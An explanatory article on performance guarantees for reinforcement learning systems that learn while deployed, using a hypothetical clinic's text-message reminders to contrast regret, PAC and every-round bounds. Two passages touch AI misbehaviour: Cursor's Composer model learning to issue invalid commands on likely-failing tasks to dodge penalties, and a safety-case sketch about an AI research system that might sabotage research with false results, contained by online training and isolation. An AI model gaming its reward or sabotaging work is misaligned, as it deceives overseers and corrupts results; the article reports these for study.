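# Performance guarantees for systems that learn while deployed, and the decision to continue, track or pause them

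## How a deployed learning system works and how its performance is defined

An online learning system keeps updating its behaviour after deployment, using the outcomes of its own use. In the more familiar arrangement, engineers train a program, freeze it and release it. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo. It learned entirely in simulation and then raced as a fixed controller, so its crashes while learning hurt nobody. An online learning system learns while serving people, so its mistakes affect them. The system may also change between its nine-hundredth user and its thousandth, and the later version may be worse.

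Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies this kind of trial-and-error learning. A program takes actions, receives a number (the reward) for each result, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its reward. In the simplest case, the multi-armed bandit, the program repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of options whose average rewards are unknown, and sees only the reward of the option it chose. The name comes from slot machines, but *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces the problem to a 1933 paper motivated by clinical trials, where someone has to decide which of several treatments for a disease the next patient gets.

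Medical systems still rarely learn while in use. Most reinforcement learning in healthcare works from existing records because unsafe experiments on patients are unacceptable, according to *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026). Text messages carry less risk. In *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (2024), Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues describe a six-month trial with 60 diabetes patients, 29 of whom received daily texts from a learning algorithm, 5,143 in all. The algorithm varied features such as positive or negative framing and mentions of loved ones. Electronic pill bottles recorded whether each patient took the medicine, and the algorithm used those records to choose later messages.

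Software companies run the same kind of loop at a very different scale. Tab, a feature of the code editor Cursor, suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025) reports in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that releasing a version and collecting the data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

### One turn of the loop

A hypothetical clinic texts each patient about collecting a prescription. Its messaging system will serve 10,000 patients, one after another, and succeeds each time a patient collects the medicine. The best available way of choosing messages succeeds with probability 0.80. The clinic's old standard reminder, the baseline, succeeds with probability 0.70, and the clinic can go back to it at any time. Management will not accept a system whose success probability is below a floor of 0.65. The clinic chose the floor and knows the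 baseline's success probability from long experience, but it doesn't know that the best available method would achieve 0.80.

Before each patient's turn, the system has a record of every earlier message and its result. It uses that record to pick a policy, the rule for choosing its actions for this patient. It then runs the episode, which here means sending one message and waiting for the result. It adds the success or failure to the record and updates its estimates before the next patient's turn.

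The record contains only the result of the message that the system sent, not what another message would have achieved with the same patient. The system's own choices also determine which data it gets, which is why the lecture notes in RL Theory's *Introduction* describe the arrangement as a closed loop. Once the system stops sending a particular wording, it learns nothing more about it.

The reward is also a design decision. Jain gives a simplified version of the scheme for Tab: 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that the programmer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which is positive exactly when p exceeds 0.25. Such schemes can go wrong when some failures are left out. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor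 at first discarded examples in which its coding model Composer issued an invalid command. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those tasks then carried no penalty. A success rate computed from the remaining examples would have overstated how well the service performed. The clinic faces a small version of this problem if, for example, it leaves patients who never reply out of its records.

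### Why performance can fall during learning

A system that always repeats what has worked best so far can get stuck on a bad choice. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, give the classic example, which applies well to the clinic. Suppose there are two wordings, which succeed with probability 0.80 and 0.60. The system tries each once, then always sends the one with the higher observed success rate. With probability 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12, the better wording fails on its first try and the worse one succeeds. The better wording's observed success rate then stays at zero, while the worse wording's can fall but never reach zero, so the system sends the worse wording to every later patient. The results from the first two patients would therefore leave at least 12 in every 100 deployments stuck at a success rate of 0.60.

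The remedy is exploration, which means occasionally trying an option that does not look best in order to learn more about it. A simple scheme sends the wording that looks better nine times in ten and otherwise picks one of the two at random. Once the system has identified the better wording, it succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.79. This is 0.01 less than if it always sent the better wording, and the loss continues for as long as the system explores this way.

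Other methods concentrate the loss on particular patients. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe the principle of optimism, under which the program acts as if each option were as good as the data plausibly allow. For example, one wording may have succeeded with 800 of 1,000 patients and another with 6 of 10. Upper bounds on their success rates, each holding with probability 0.95, are about 0.84 for the first wording and 0.99 for the second. An optimistic system therefore sends the next patient the second wording. If the true success rates match the observed ones, that patient's chance of success drops from 0.80 to 0.60, even though the algorithm is working as designed.

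In larger systems, performance can fluctuate for more reasons. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) describes policies that repeatedly improve, deteriorate and recover while learning a single task. Besides deliberate exploration, it points to the closed loop itself, neural networks that only approximate the quantities they estimate, and methods that spread errors by updating one estimate from another. Sometimes a policy gets dramatically worse after a good start. *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2019) likewise describes sharp drops as common, for instance when a program starts exploring unfamiliar situations. Jackson and colleagues write that a new version of Composer, which can be ready about every five hours, may be worse than the last one in unexpected ways, and Cursor runs it through a set of tests before release.

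### The definitions in symbols

An *episode* is one complete use of the system, here one patient, and episodes are numbered k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In other settings an episode can include many decisions, such as the daily choices in a course of treatment. The *policy* in episode k, written πₖ, is the rule the system uses to choose its actions in that episode. It may involve chance, as in the nine-times-in-ten scheme. The outcome Yₖ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and Hₖ₋₁ is the record of everything that happened before episode k.

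The *current value* is the expected outcome of the next episode under the policy now in use, given everything learned so far:

Vₖ = E(Yₖ | Hₖ₋₁)

E means "expected value of" and the vertical bar means "given". The record fixes the policy, so Vₖ is a property of one system at one moment. In the clinic, Vₖ is the probability that the next message works.

The current value is still an average over the patients who might come next. A current value of 0.70 could mean 0.75 for nine patients in ten and 0.25 for the tenth, and *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* warns that such an average can hide harm to smaller groups. If the system has information about a patient before it chooses a message, the clinic can define a current value for that kind of patient. Dann and colleagues do this in their own framework because a system with little experience of unusual patients may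 treat them much less reliably.

The *gap* is the value of the best available policy minus the current value, Δₖ = V* − Vₖ. With V* = 0.80, a policy worth 0.60 has a gap of 0.20. *Regret* is the sum of the gaps over all episodes so far:

R(T) = Σ Δₖ, summed over k = 1, …, T

A clinic that uses the 0.60 policy for 1,000 patients adds 200 to its regret, which means it should expect 200 fewer successes than with the best policy.

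Definitions of regret vary in the literature. The sum of gaps above belongs to a single run, meaning one deployment from start to finish, and *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses it in that form. Gazi and colleagues instead define regret as an expectation over everything random in the environment and the algorithm, which makes it an average over all possible runs. Another version compares the system with whichever option did best in that run, even if it did best by luck. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) shows the problem with this version using options that are all fair coins. No choice among them can be a mistake, so the sum of gaps is zero. But if two such coins are tossed 10,000 times each, the luckier one will exceed 5,000 heads by about 28 on average, and this version would count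 that excess as regret even though the system could not have known which coin would be luckier.

Bounds on any of these quantities depend on data that may be unrepresentative by chance, so each bound comes with a *failure probability* δ, the chance, fixed in advance, that the bound does not hold. If δ = 0.05 and the clinic could repeat its whole deployment many times, the bound would fail in at most 5% of the repetitions. δ is separate from the share of patients for whom the message fails, which is 20% even under the best policy. The clinic cannot directly check whether the bound failed in its own deployment.

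It also cannot look up the current value. Dann and colleagues stress that the gaps stay hidden while the system runs, because anyone watching sees only sample outcomes. One success is weak evidence, since it is only a third more likely under a policy worth 0.80 than under one worth 0.60. Two hundred patients treated under an unchanged policy would be enough to distinguish the two, with about 160 successes at 0.80 and about 120 at 0.60, give or take six or seven by chance. But a learning system may change its policy after every patient, so there may never be 200 outcomes from the same policy. This is the main reason measuring the current value is harder than measuring the quality of a fixed product.

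### Three different "expected" performances

People use "expected performance" or "average performance" for at least three things.

"The expected outcome for patient k" can mean either of two quantities. The current value, Vₖ, is the expected outcome given this system's actual history. The *mean over runs*, E(Vₖ), is the average of the current value over all the ways the learning could have gone up to this point. The two are equal before the first patient, when there is no history yet, and they differ once chance makes the runs diverge.

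Suppose half of all possible runs now have a policy with a value of 0.80 and the other half have one with a value of 0.60. The mean over runs is 0.70, which equals the baseline and is above the floor of 0.65. But half the runs are below the floor, and none has a current value of 0.70.

The numbers are made up, but the pattern is plausible. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, observe that performance during training often falls into two clusters, one near the starting level and one near the final level. In a case from *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), most runs scored −450 and some scored −250, so the mean of about −425 described hardly any of them.

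The distance can be much larger when results multiply instead of adding up. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game in which a player bets all their money on each toss of a fair coin, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. Starting from 100, two tosses lead to 225, 90, 90 or 36 with equal probability. The mean is 110.25, a gain of 5% per toss, but three players in four have lost money, and almost everyone who keeps playing ends up close to zero. The clinic's problem is milder because success rates stay between 0 and 1, so they cannot drift that far apart.

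The *average over episodes* is the mean of the current values across the episodes of one run, (V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₖ)/k. It includes only policies the clinic actually used, but it mixes the present policy with all earlier ones. If the best value V* stays constant, regret gives the same information, because the average after T episodes is V* − R(T)/T.

Suppose the last of the 10,000 patients is arriving in two runs, both drawn from the two halves above. In one, the system used a 0.60 policy for the first 2,000 patients and has used a 0.80 policy since. In the other, it used a 0.80 policy for the first 9,000 patients, then switched to a 0.60 policy for the last 1,000 because chance results made it look better.

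| Run | Current value | Mean over runs | Average over episodes | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow start, now good | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 400 |
| Good start, now bad | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 200 |

The run that is now below the floor has the better average and half the regret.

Published results often mix old and new policies in the same way. In the trial by Lauffenburger and colleagues, patients who received the learned messages took their medicine 74.3% of the time, compared with 67.7% for patients who received no messages. Those figures cover the full six months, including the early weeks when the algorithm had learned little, so they are closer to an average over episodes than to the value of the policy in use at the end. The researchers also report that the algorithm's model explained a growing share of the variation in adherence as the trial went on. This shows that its predictions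 improved, which can happen without adherence rising. The researchers take it as a sign that the messages also became more effective, which it may be.

Statisticians already distinguish one system from the average system in ordinary prediction models. In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) separate the error of the model fitted to the data at hand from the average error of models fitted to many data sets of the same size. They say that a practitioner deploying a specific model wants to know that model's error, while the average may interest a researcher comparing fitting methods. Cross-validation, the standard technique of training on part of the data and testing on the rest, estimates the average. For ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise, they prove that once the input data are fixed, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of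 the fitted model's true error, so it gives no information about that error.

The mean over runs is a sensible guide for a clinic still choosing which learning algorithm to install, and the average over episodes is the right figure for a yearly account of how many patients the system helped. But a manager deciding today whether to leave the system running needs to compare the current value with the floor of 0.65, because tomorrow's patients will get the policy now in use in this one run. A bound on regret generally doesn't determine the current value, but a certificate, an interval computed before the episode, is meant to contain it.

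## What a bound on average performance leaves open

Most theoretical guarantees for online learning systems are bounds on regret, the sum over a run of the gaps in expected performance between the best option and the one chosen. A typical bound grows like the square root of the number of episodes. To see why, suppose a learner chooses between two treatments for each of T patients, and one treatment is worse by a gap Δ. The learner needs on the order of 1/Δ² tries of the worse treatment to tell them apart, and each try adds Δ to the regret, for a total of about 1/Δ. This total grows as the gap shrinks, but regret can't exceed TΔ, the amount if every patient got the worse treatment. Regret is therefore largest when the two amounts are equal, at Δ = 1/√T, where each is √T. For 10,000 patients, that means a gap of 0.01 and a regret of about 100, leaving out constants.

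Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise for an optimistic algorithm that chooses among A options. Its regret, averaged over all possible runs, is at most

8√(A · T · ln(T²/δ))

where δ is a setting that controls how generous the algorithm's upper bounds are. In the worst case, no algorithm can improve on this by more than constant and logarithmic factors. Dividing by T turns the total into an average. If regret is at most C√T, the average gap is at most C/√T, which shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. Halving it takes four times as many patients.

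The constants matter at the scale of a clinic. With two wordings, 10,000 patients and δ = 0.05, the formula limits the loss to about 5,240 expected successes. But if the wordings succeed with probability 0.80 and 0.60, sending the worse one to everybody would lose only 2,000, so the bound is correct but useless here. The guaranteed average gap would fall to 0.02 only after about 11 million patients. The same theorem includes a second bound, which is about 1,070 in this example, but the clinic would need to know the actual gap of 0.20 between the wordings to compute it.

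Suppose the clinic has a much better guarantee than this, with regret of at most 2√T for every T and a failure probability of 0.05. After 10,000 patients, the regret is at most 200 and the average gap at most 0.02, so the average over episodes is at least 0.78, compared with 0.70 for the old reminder.

### What an average gap of 0.02 allows

A policy that never works has a gap of 0.80, so the guarantee allows 250 consecutive patients (200/0.80) to get messages with no chance of success, provided everyone else gets the best available policy. A patient served below the floor of 0.65 has a gap of more than 0.15, so up to 1,333 patients can be served below the floor. The earlier example run, which starts well and ends below the floor, has a regret of 200 and so also satisfies the bound.

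Because the bound holds for every T, it limits a bad start. The system can fail with certainty for at most its first six patients before the sum of the gaps exceeds the allowed 2√T. But a system that starts well leaves this allowance unused as it grows. After 10,000 patients, the bound allows 250 certain failures in a row, and after a million it allows 2,500. It therefore allows the longest bad stretches in the systems that have run well for longest, while a manager would assume roughly the opposite from a good record.

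The bound is 199.99 after 9,999 patients and 200 after 10,000, but the 0.01 difference doesn't limit the last patient's gap, because the actual regret can be below both bounds. For example, it might have been 150 after 9,999 patients and 150.8 after 10,000, which would make the last patient's gap 0.80. The bound implies only that this gap is at most 200, and it could never have been more than 0.80 anyway.

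None of this makes 250 failures in a row likely. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) explains that the upper bounds in well-known optimistic algorithms widen with the logarithm of the number of episodes, so an option the system has left alone for a long time slowly starts to look promising again. The system then tries it once more, and this cycle never stops. In a clinic with two wordings, the resulting mistakes would affect single patients scattered through the run. Long bad stretches are more plausible in large systems whose policies can deteriorate for other reasons, but those systems rarely have a proven regret bound.

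The same paper shows how little a regret bound rules out by constructing a learner that uses the best policy except when the growing bound leaves room for another mistake. In the clinic, with a bad wording worth 0.60, this learner would depart from the best policy for about one patient in 20 around the 10,000th patient and one in 200 around the millionth. Nobody would build such a system, but it satisfies the bound. Dann and colleagues are mainly worried about medical uses, where a few severe complications can produce the same sum of gaps as many minor side effects. For example, 250 patients with a gap of 0.80 add as much regret as 10,000 patients with a gap of 0.02.

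### A random policy from the run, and the latest one

A regret bound can still give a guarantee for a single policy. The method is called online-to-batch conversion, and *Online Learning* (2019), a textbook, traces it to papers from 1999 and 2004. The clinic stops the learning after T patients, picks one of the T policies it has used, each with equal probability, and uses that one unchanged from then on. The expected gap of the policy it picks is

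(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T)/T = R(T)/T

which is at most 0.02 in the clinic.

This bound doesn't apply to the latest policy. If 250 of the 10,000 policies are useless, a policy drawn at random has a 2.5% chance of being useless, wherever in the run those 250 are. But if they are the last 250, the latest policy is certain to be useless. It is reasonable to expect the latest policy to be better than a random earlier one, since it is based on the most data, but that expectation comes from experience with learning systems and not from the bound. The clinic could get the guarantee by drawing a stopping date at random in advance and keeping the latest policy on that day. The guarantee doesn't cover the policy a manager finds when checking the system after a complaint or at the end of the year, because those dates weren't drawn at random.

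Even with the random draw, an expected gap of 0.02 is compatible with a small chance of drawing a very bad policy. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the gap exceeds some amount x is at most 0.02/x. The chance of drawing a policy below the floor is therefore at most 0.02/0.15, or about 13%. With 95% confidence, the clinic can conclude only that the gap is at most 0.02/0.05, or 0.40. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018), an early use of the conversion in reinforcement learning, gives its guarantee with probability 2/3, so its bound on the gap is only three times the expected gap. *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the general condition that the average regret has to fall below the tolerated gap multiplied by δ, the allowed probability of exceeding that gap. For the clinic's floor, that is 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.0075, which takes about 71,000 patients under the 2√T guarantee.

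Testing policies helps more than waiting. The procedure in *Optimistic Q-learning for average reward and episodic reinforcement learning* (2024) repeats the whole run about 3 ln(1/δ) times, draws a policy from each run, and keeps the one that performs best in testing. With δ = 0.05, that takes nine runs, or 90,000 patients. Drawing two policies from the run the clinic already has would take fewer patients. The chance that both are below the floor is at most 0.133², or about 1.8%, and testing each on 200 new patients would usually reveal a large difference between them.

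The clinic could skip the fresh patients and choose a policy using the results already in its record, but it might then do worse than choosing at random. *Adaptive Weighted Averaging* (Bhaskara, Cutkosky and colleagues, 2026) studies how to pick the largest of several unknown values from one noisy observation of each. When the values are fixed in advance and the observations are independent, the paper gives a rule that never does worse than a random draw and often does better. In a learning system, each policy depends on earlier results, and the paper proves that any rule that beats a random draw in some cases must then lose to it in others.

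A two-patient example shows how choosing a policy by its observed result can go wrong. The first policy has a success rate of 0.50. If it succeeds, the system moves to a policy with a success rate of 0.75, and if it fails, to one with a rate of 0.25. The clinic then keeps whichever policy had the better result, or tosses a coin if the results were equal. If the first patient is a success and the second a failure, the clinic keeps the 0.50 policy and discards the 0.75 one. If the results are reversed, it keeps the 0.25 policy and discards the 0.50 one. It therefore keeps the worse policy whenever the results differ, and its expected success rate is 0.47, compared with 0.50 if it always chose by coin toss. Bhaskara and colleagues avoid the problem by testing early policies on later data, but that requires data that can be used to score any policy, and the clinic records only the result of the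 message it sent.

Another approach is to change the learner. In *Anytime Online-to-Batch Conversions, Optimism, and Acceleration* (2019), the policy in use is always a running average of all the learner's proposals so far, so the average bound also applies to the latest policy. This works for convex problems, where a blend of two policies never does worse than the average of their results, but neural networks don't have that property.

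In some settings, guaranteeing the latest policy is provably harder. *The Harder Path* (2026) considers a zero-sum game in which each of two players sees only their own results. The average of their policies can approach the solution at a rate of 1/√T, but the latest policies can't approach it faster than 1/T^¼. Leaving out constants, getting within 0.02 of the solution takes 2,500 rounds for the average and 6.25 million for the latest. A guarantee for the latest policy in every round implies one for the random draw, as *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) notes, but the reverse is false.

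If the clinic only wants to find one good policy and then freeze it, low regret may be the wrong aim. *Beyond No Regret* (2021) argues that a learner can find a good policy more efficiently by exploring much more aggressively than low regret would allow. The patients treated during that exploration would get worse care on average.

### Counting the bad episodes

Another guarantee for a system that keeps running, the PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound, limits the number of episodes in which the gap exceeds a chosen tolerance ε, and the limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε = 0.15, it limits the number of patients the clinic serves below its floor. The regret bound also limits that number, to 1,333, but its limit grows as the clinic serves more patients, whereas a PAC limit covers the system's whole life. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) uses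 another common meaning of the term, in which the learner hands over one policy after a stated number of episodes, and that policy is within ε of the best. This second meaning suits a system that stops learning.

A PAC bound does not limit gaps smaller than the tolerance. A system that succeeds with probability 0.66 for every patient never drops below the floor, although it is worse than the old reminder. According to the 2017 paper by Dann and colleagues, many PAC algorithms behave somewhat like this by design, because they stop learning once they have found a policy within ε of optimal.

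That paper proposes *uniform-PAC* bounds, which limit the counts for all tolerances at once with a single failure probability. Suppose that, for every ε, at most 1/ε² of the clinic's patients ever have a gap above ε. (Real algorithms have far larger limits.) This implies a regret bound, because the sum of the gaps equals the area under a curve that shows, for each ε, how many patients have a gap above it. With 10,000 patients, the curve can't be higher than 10,000. This is the tighter limit for ε below 0.01, where the area is therefore at most 100. From 0.01 to 0.80, the limit of 1/ε² adds at most 98.75. Regret is therefore at most 199, practically the same as before, but the uniform-PAC bound is much more informative about bad policies.

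| Patients who may get a policy that is | Regret of at most 200 | Uniform-PAC limit of 1/ε² |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than the old reminder (gap above 0.10) | 1,999 | 100 |
| Below the floor (gap above 0.15) | 1,333 | 44 |
| Certain to fail (gap of 0.80) | 250 | 1 |

The regret column covers 10,000 patients, and the other column covers all patients the system will ever serve. A system with a guarantee that covers all patients also converges to the best policy with probability at least 1 − δ. The paper's algorithm, UBEV, achieves this with confidence intervals whose width depends on how often the system has tried an option, not on how many episodes have passed, so an option that has done badly doesn't become attractive again merely because time has passed.

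Dann and colleagues prove that, for small enough ε, no algorithm can have both a finite PAC bound and a mean regret over runs that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. A system that tries a wording only finitely often can get stuck on a worse one after an unlucky start. If that happens in 5% of runs and adds 0.20 to regret per patient in those runs, the mean regret rises by 0.01 with every patient indefinitely. For mean regret to grow more slowly than the number of patients, the system would have to keep testing discarded wordings forever, which a finite PAC bound rules out. The clinic therefore has to choose between making occasional mistakes indefinitely and accepting a small chance of settling permanently on a worse wording.

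Uniform-PAC doesn't limit when the shortfalls happen, so the 44 patients below the floor could be the next 44. Liu and colleagues raise this objection for clinical trials, where later patients ought to get better treatment as the evidence accumulates, and propose bounding the gap in every round instead. Because the gaps are hidden, the manager can't tell how many of the 44 have already been served. Still, 44 patients in the life of a system is not many, and plenty of organisations would be content with that.

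### When an average is enough

Steier calls regret a measure for settings where occasional mistakes are tolerable, and gives a clinical trial as an example where they aren't. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has argued that settings where such mistakes are tolerable are common, or that people can create them. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) build on his argument in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. Their sketch concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. They propose to keep training the system while it is in use, so that its average error rate stays low, and to use it only where a low error rate is good enough.

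Christiano calls a setting low-stakes if a few decisions can do only a little damage. Let ρ be the most damage a single decision can do and k the delay, counted in decisions, before the system can learn from a result. The system can then do roughly ρk damage before retraining can correct it, and the setting is low-stakes if ρk is small compared with everything at stake. With a perfect objective, training could keep the total loss over T decisions, compared with a well-behaved system, on the order of ρk√T. Since this grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks, and nobody needs to know which decisions were bad. A new situation may make the system worse for a while, but it learns from the new results and recovers before the losses add up to much.

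For the clinic, the argument has five premises:

1. A bad message does little harm. This is plausible for hay fever tablets, which a patient can just as well collect next week. It isn't for insulin, where a missed collection can put someone in hospital, and retraining the system won't undo that.
2. It doesn't matter how the losses are distributed. Two hundred missed collections would have to be about equally bad whether they are spread over 10,000 patients or concentrated among 250. If those 250 all speak the same minority language, most clinics would disagree. A clinic that sets a floor has already decided that the average isn't all it cares about.
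3. The record measures what the clinic wants. The system learns from collected prescriptions, but a collected medicine can stay in the cupboard. If an alarming message gets people to the pharmacy and puts them off the treatment, more training will make the problem worse.
4. Results arrive quickly. In the simplified clinic each result is in before the next message goes out, so k = 1 and ρk is at most 0.80. But if patients have a week to collect, a clinic that really waited for each result would need 192 years to serve 10,000 of them. A more realistic clinic sends 100 messages a day and has about 700 results outstanding at any time. Then ρk is 560 successes, out of the 8,000 that the best policy would achieve, and ρk√T is 56,000, which is no limit at all.
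5. The learner actually has a regret bound, and a small enough one. The theorem by Chen and colleagues covers a clinic with two wordings but is empty at 10,000 patients. The standard proofs for systems trained by gradient descent assume a convex problem, so for neural networks this premise rests on experience. Buhl and colleagues list it among the claims that a developer would still have to defend, namely that the error rate won't drift past a set limit during use.

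The fourth premise is the one I would expect a clinic to overlook, since nothing about the messages themselves gives it away.

Some of these premises depend on how an organisation sets up the deployment. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, one copy of the research system works in a data centre with no outside connection for a fixed period, such as 12 hours. It sends back something like a research paper, and the operators then reset the data centre, which limits how far bad actions can build up. Buhl and colleagues think this plausibly makes the setting low-stakes, but they don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument from the sketch as a whole.

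A simpler option is for a nurse to phone every patient who hasn't collected the medicine within three days. A failed message would then usually lead to a phone call and a short delay, and 250 failures in a row would mean 250 phone calls. For most medicines the average would be good enough, and the clinic could leave the system running without knowing how well it is currently performing, but three days may be too long to wait for insulin.

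## Guarantees that hold in every round

For insulin, the clinic needs a limit on each patient's gap, and some learning algorithms come with one. Liu and colleagues call it a *uniform last-iterate guarantee*, "last iterate" being the mathematical name for the latest policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, it holds that

Δₜ ≤ F(δ, t) for every t = 1, 2, 3, …

where F is a formula that the clinic can write down in advance and that eventually shrinks as t grows. A single failure probability covers all patients together. With δ = 0.05, at least 95% of deployments would have no patient whose gap exceeds the limit, however long they ran.

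Suppose the clinic had such a guarantee with F = 1/√t. (Real algorithms have larger limits.) The gap for the 10,000th patient would then be at most 0.01. A regret bound follows by adding up the limits. Since 1/√t is never more than 2(√t − √(t − 1)), neighbouring terms cancel in the sum, and

R(T) ≤ 1/√1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√T ≤ 2√T

This is the same regret guarantee as in the earlier example, which on its own allowed 250 useless messages in a row. It also follows that there is a uniform-PAC limit, which caps the number of episodes whose gap exceeds ε, for every tolerance ε. The gap can exceed 0.15 only while 1/√t exceeds 0.15, so only the first 44 patients can fall below the floor. The uniform-PAC limit of 1/ε² also allowed 44 such patients, but they could come at any time.

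Bounds on regret or on the number of bad episodes don't imply an every-round guarantee, because they depend too little on the order of the episodes. Suppose patient 20 has a gap of 0.20 and patient 9,000 has a gap of zero. Swapping the two gaps lowers the running total between these patients and leaves it the same everywhere else, so any regret bound that held before still holds. The number of patients above each tolerance also stays the same. But patient 9,000 now has a gap of 0.20, where the every-round guarantee would allow about 0.01.

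Liu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have a limit that shrinks faster than 1/√t on every problem. A limit of t^(−0.6), for example, would add up to a regret of order T^0.4, which no algorithm can achieve on every problem. When the options are few and distinct, the guarantee also forces the system to settle on the best one. If the only alternative to the best wording is 0.20 worse, the system may send only the best wording once the limit falls below 0.20.

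### Successive elimination

The simplest algorithm with this kind of guarantee is successive elimination. It keeps a list of wordings that might still be the best and works as follows:

1. It sends each wording once.
2. It then sends whichever wording on the list has had the fewest uses, so that all of them stay level.
3. After each result, it updates that wording's observed success rate and puts an interval around it, from the observed rate minus a radius to the observed rate plus the radius.
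4. If the top of one wording's interval is below the bottom of another's, it removes the lower one from the list for good.
5. It carries on with the remaining wordings.

With K wordings and n trials of each, the radius is

r(n) = √(ln(4Kn²/δ) / (2n))

This comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of n results between 0 and 1 is likely to be from its true mean. The logarithm includes n² because the system checks the intervals after every result. With this term, the n-th check of each wording has a failure probability of δ/(2Kn²), and these probabilities add up to about 0.82δ over all wordings and checks, even in a run that never ends.

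Suppose every interval contains its wording's true success rate. The best wording then stays on the list, because the top of its interval is at or above its true rate, and no other wording's lower end can exceed that rate. Any other wording still on the list has an interval that overlaps the best one's, so their observed rates differ by at most 2r(n). Each observed rate is within r(n) of the true rate, so the true rates differ by at most 4r(n), which is the limit on the gap.

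The algorithm never returns a removed wording to the list. It does not need to test that wording again as long as the success rates stay fixed, because a wording that was worse than another at the 2,000th patient is still worse at the 200,000th. If the rates can change, this argument fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

### How long the clinic would have to wait

The clinic has two wordings, so K = 2, and it sets δ = 0.05. After 1,000 trials of each, the radius is

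r(1,000) = √(ln(160,000,000)/2,000) ≈ 0.097

and a wording that is still on the list can have a gap of up to 0.39. If the best wording succeeds with probability 0.80, the other could be as low as 0.41. Bringing the limit down to 0.15, the distance from 0.80 to the floor, takes about 8,200 trials of each wording, or 16,400 patients. The clinic has only 10,000. When they have all had their messages, the limit is still 0.19. Liu and colleagues' own theorem, which trades precision for a simpler formula, gives 0.26 at that point.

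The actual result would probably be much better than the limit. If the wordings succeed with probability 0.80 and 0.60 and the observed rates match, the intervals separate after about 940 trials of each, and everyone after the first 1,900 patients or so gets the better wording. The guarantee ensures this only after about 4,370 trials of each, because it must allow for observed rates that are off by nearly the full radius in the unlucky direction. When the results are clear, bounds computed from the run's data can be tighter than a formula fixed in advance.

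Another difficulty is that the clinic knows the old reminder's success rate, 0.70, but not the best wording's. If the old reminder is one of the options, the best option is worth at least 0.70, so a gap of at most 0.05 would guarantee a value above the floor. Ensuring a gap that small takes about 89,000 trials of each option. The clinic can infer little about the value from a limit on the gap unless it knows how good the best policy is.

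The guarantee also depends on how the system chooses between the remaining wordings. If it alternates between wordings worth 0.80 and 0.60, every second patient gets a policy below the floor, whereas if it tosses a coin for each patient, everyone gets a policy worth 0.70. With two wordings left, the coin toss halves the limit on the gap, so the limit falls to 0.15 after roughly 3,600 patients. But this is little reassurance for the clinic, because about the same number of people collect their medicine either way.

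A variant called phased elimination drops a wording only at the end of a phase, if its observed rate is too far behind. With the clinic's settings, it sends each wording 41 times in the first phase, 207 times in the second and 931 times in the third. If the observed rates match the true ones, it drops the worse wording after the third phase, somewhat later than successive elimination would. But it can send the same wording to 931 patients in a row, more than enough to measure how well that wording works.

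The waiting times grow with the number of options. With 20 wordings and 10,000 patients, each wording gets about 500 trials if none is dropped, and the limit is 0.56. Liu and colleagues also cover wordings that share features, such as tone or length, where the limit depends mainly on the number of features. For treatments with several decisions, their algorithm applies elimination to complete treatment policies. If a patient can be in any of 10 conditions at each of 5 visits, and the system chooses between 2 actions each time, there are 2⁵⁰ policies, about a million billion. The algorithm works through every policy, so nobody could run it even on a problem of this size. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its limit is 2,500/√t, which reaches 0.15 after 278 million patients.

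### Optimistic algorithms

Optimistic algorithms send the wording with the highest upper bound and never rule any out. In the usual version, UCB ("upper confidence bound"), the upper bound is the observed success rate plus a bonus of √(ln(2t²/δ)/N), where N is the number of times the wording has been used and t is the total number of patients so far.

The growing ln t keeps bringing neglected wordings back. Liu and colleagues show that it also rules out an every-round guarantee, because the limit would eventually fall below the gap of the worse wording, and the system could then never send that wording again.

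An algorithm called lil'UCB avoids the growing bonus because its bonus, √((ln ln N + ln(6/δ))/N), depends only on N, the number of times the system has used that wording. "Lil" stands for the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far averages stray over an endless series of trials. The algorithm sends a worse wording only finitely often and has a near-optimal uniform-PAC bound, but it can still send the worse wording very late.

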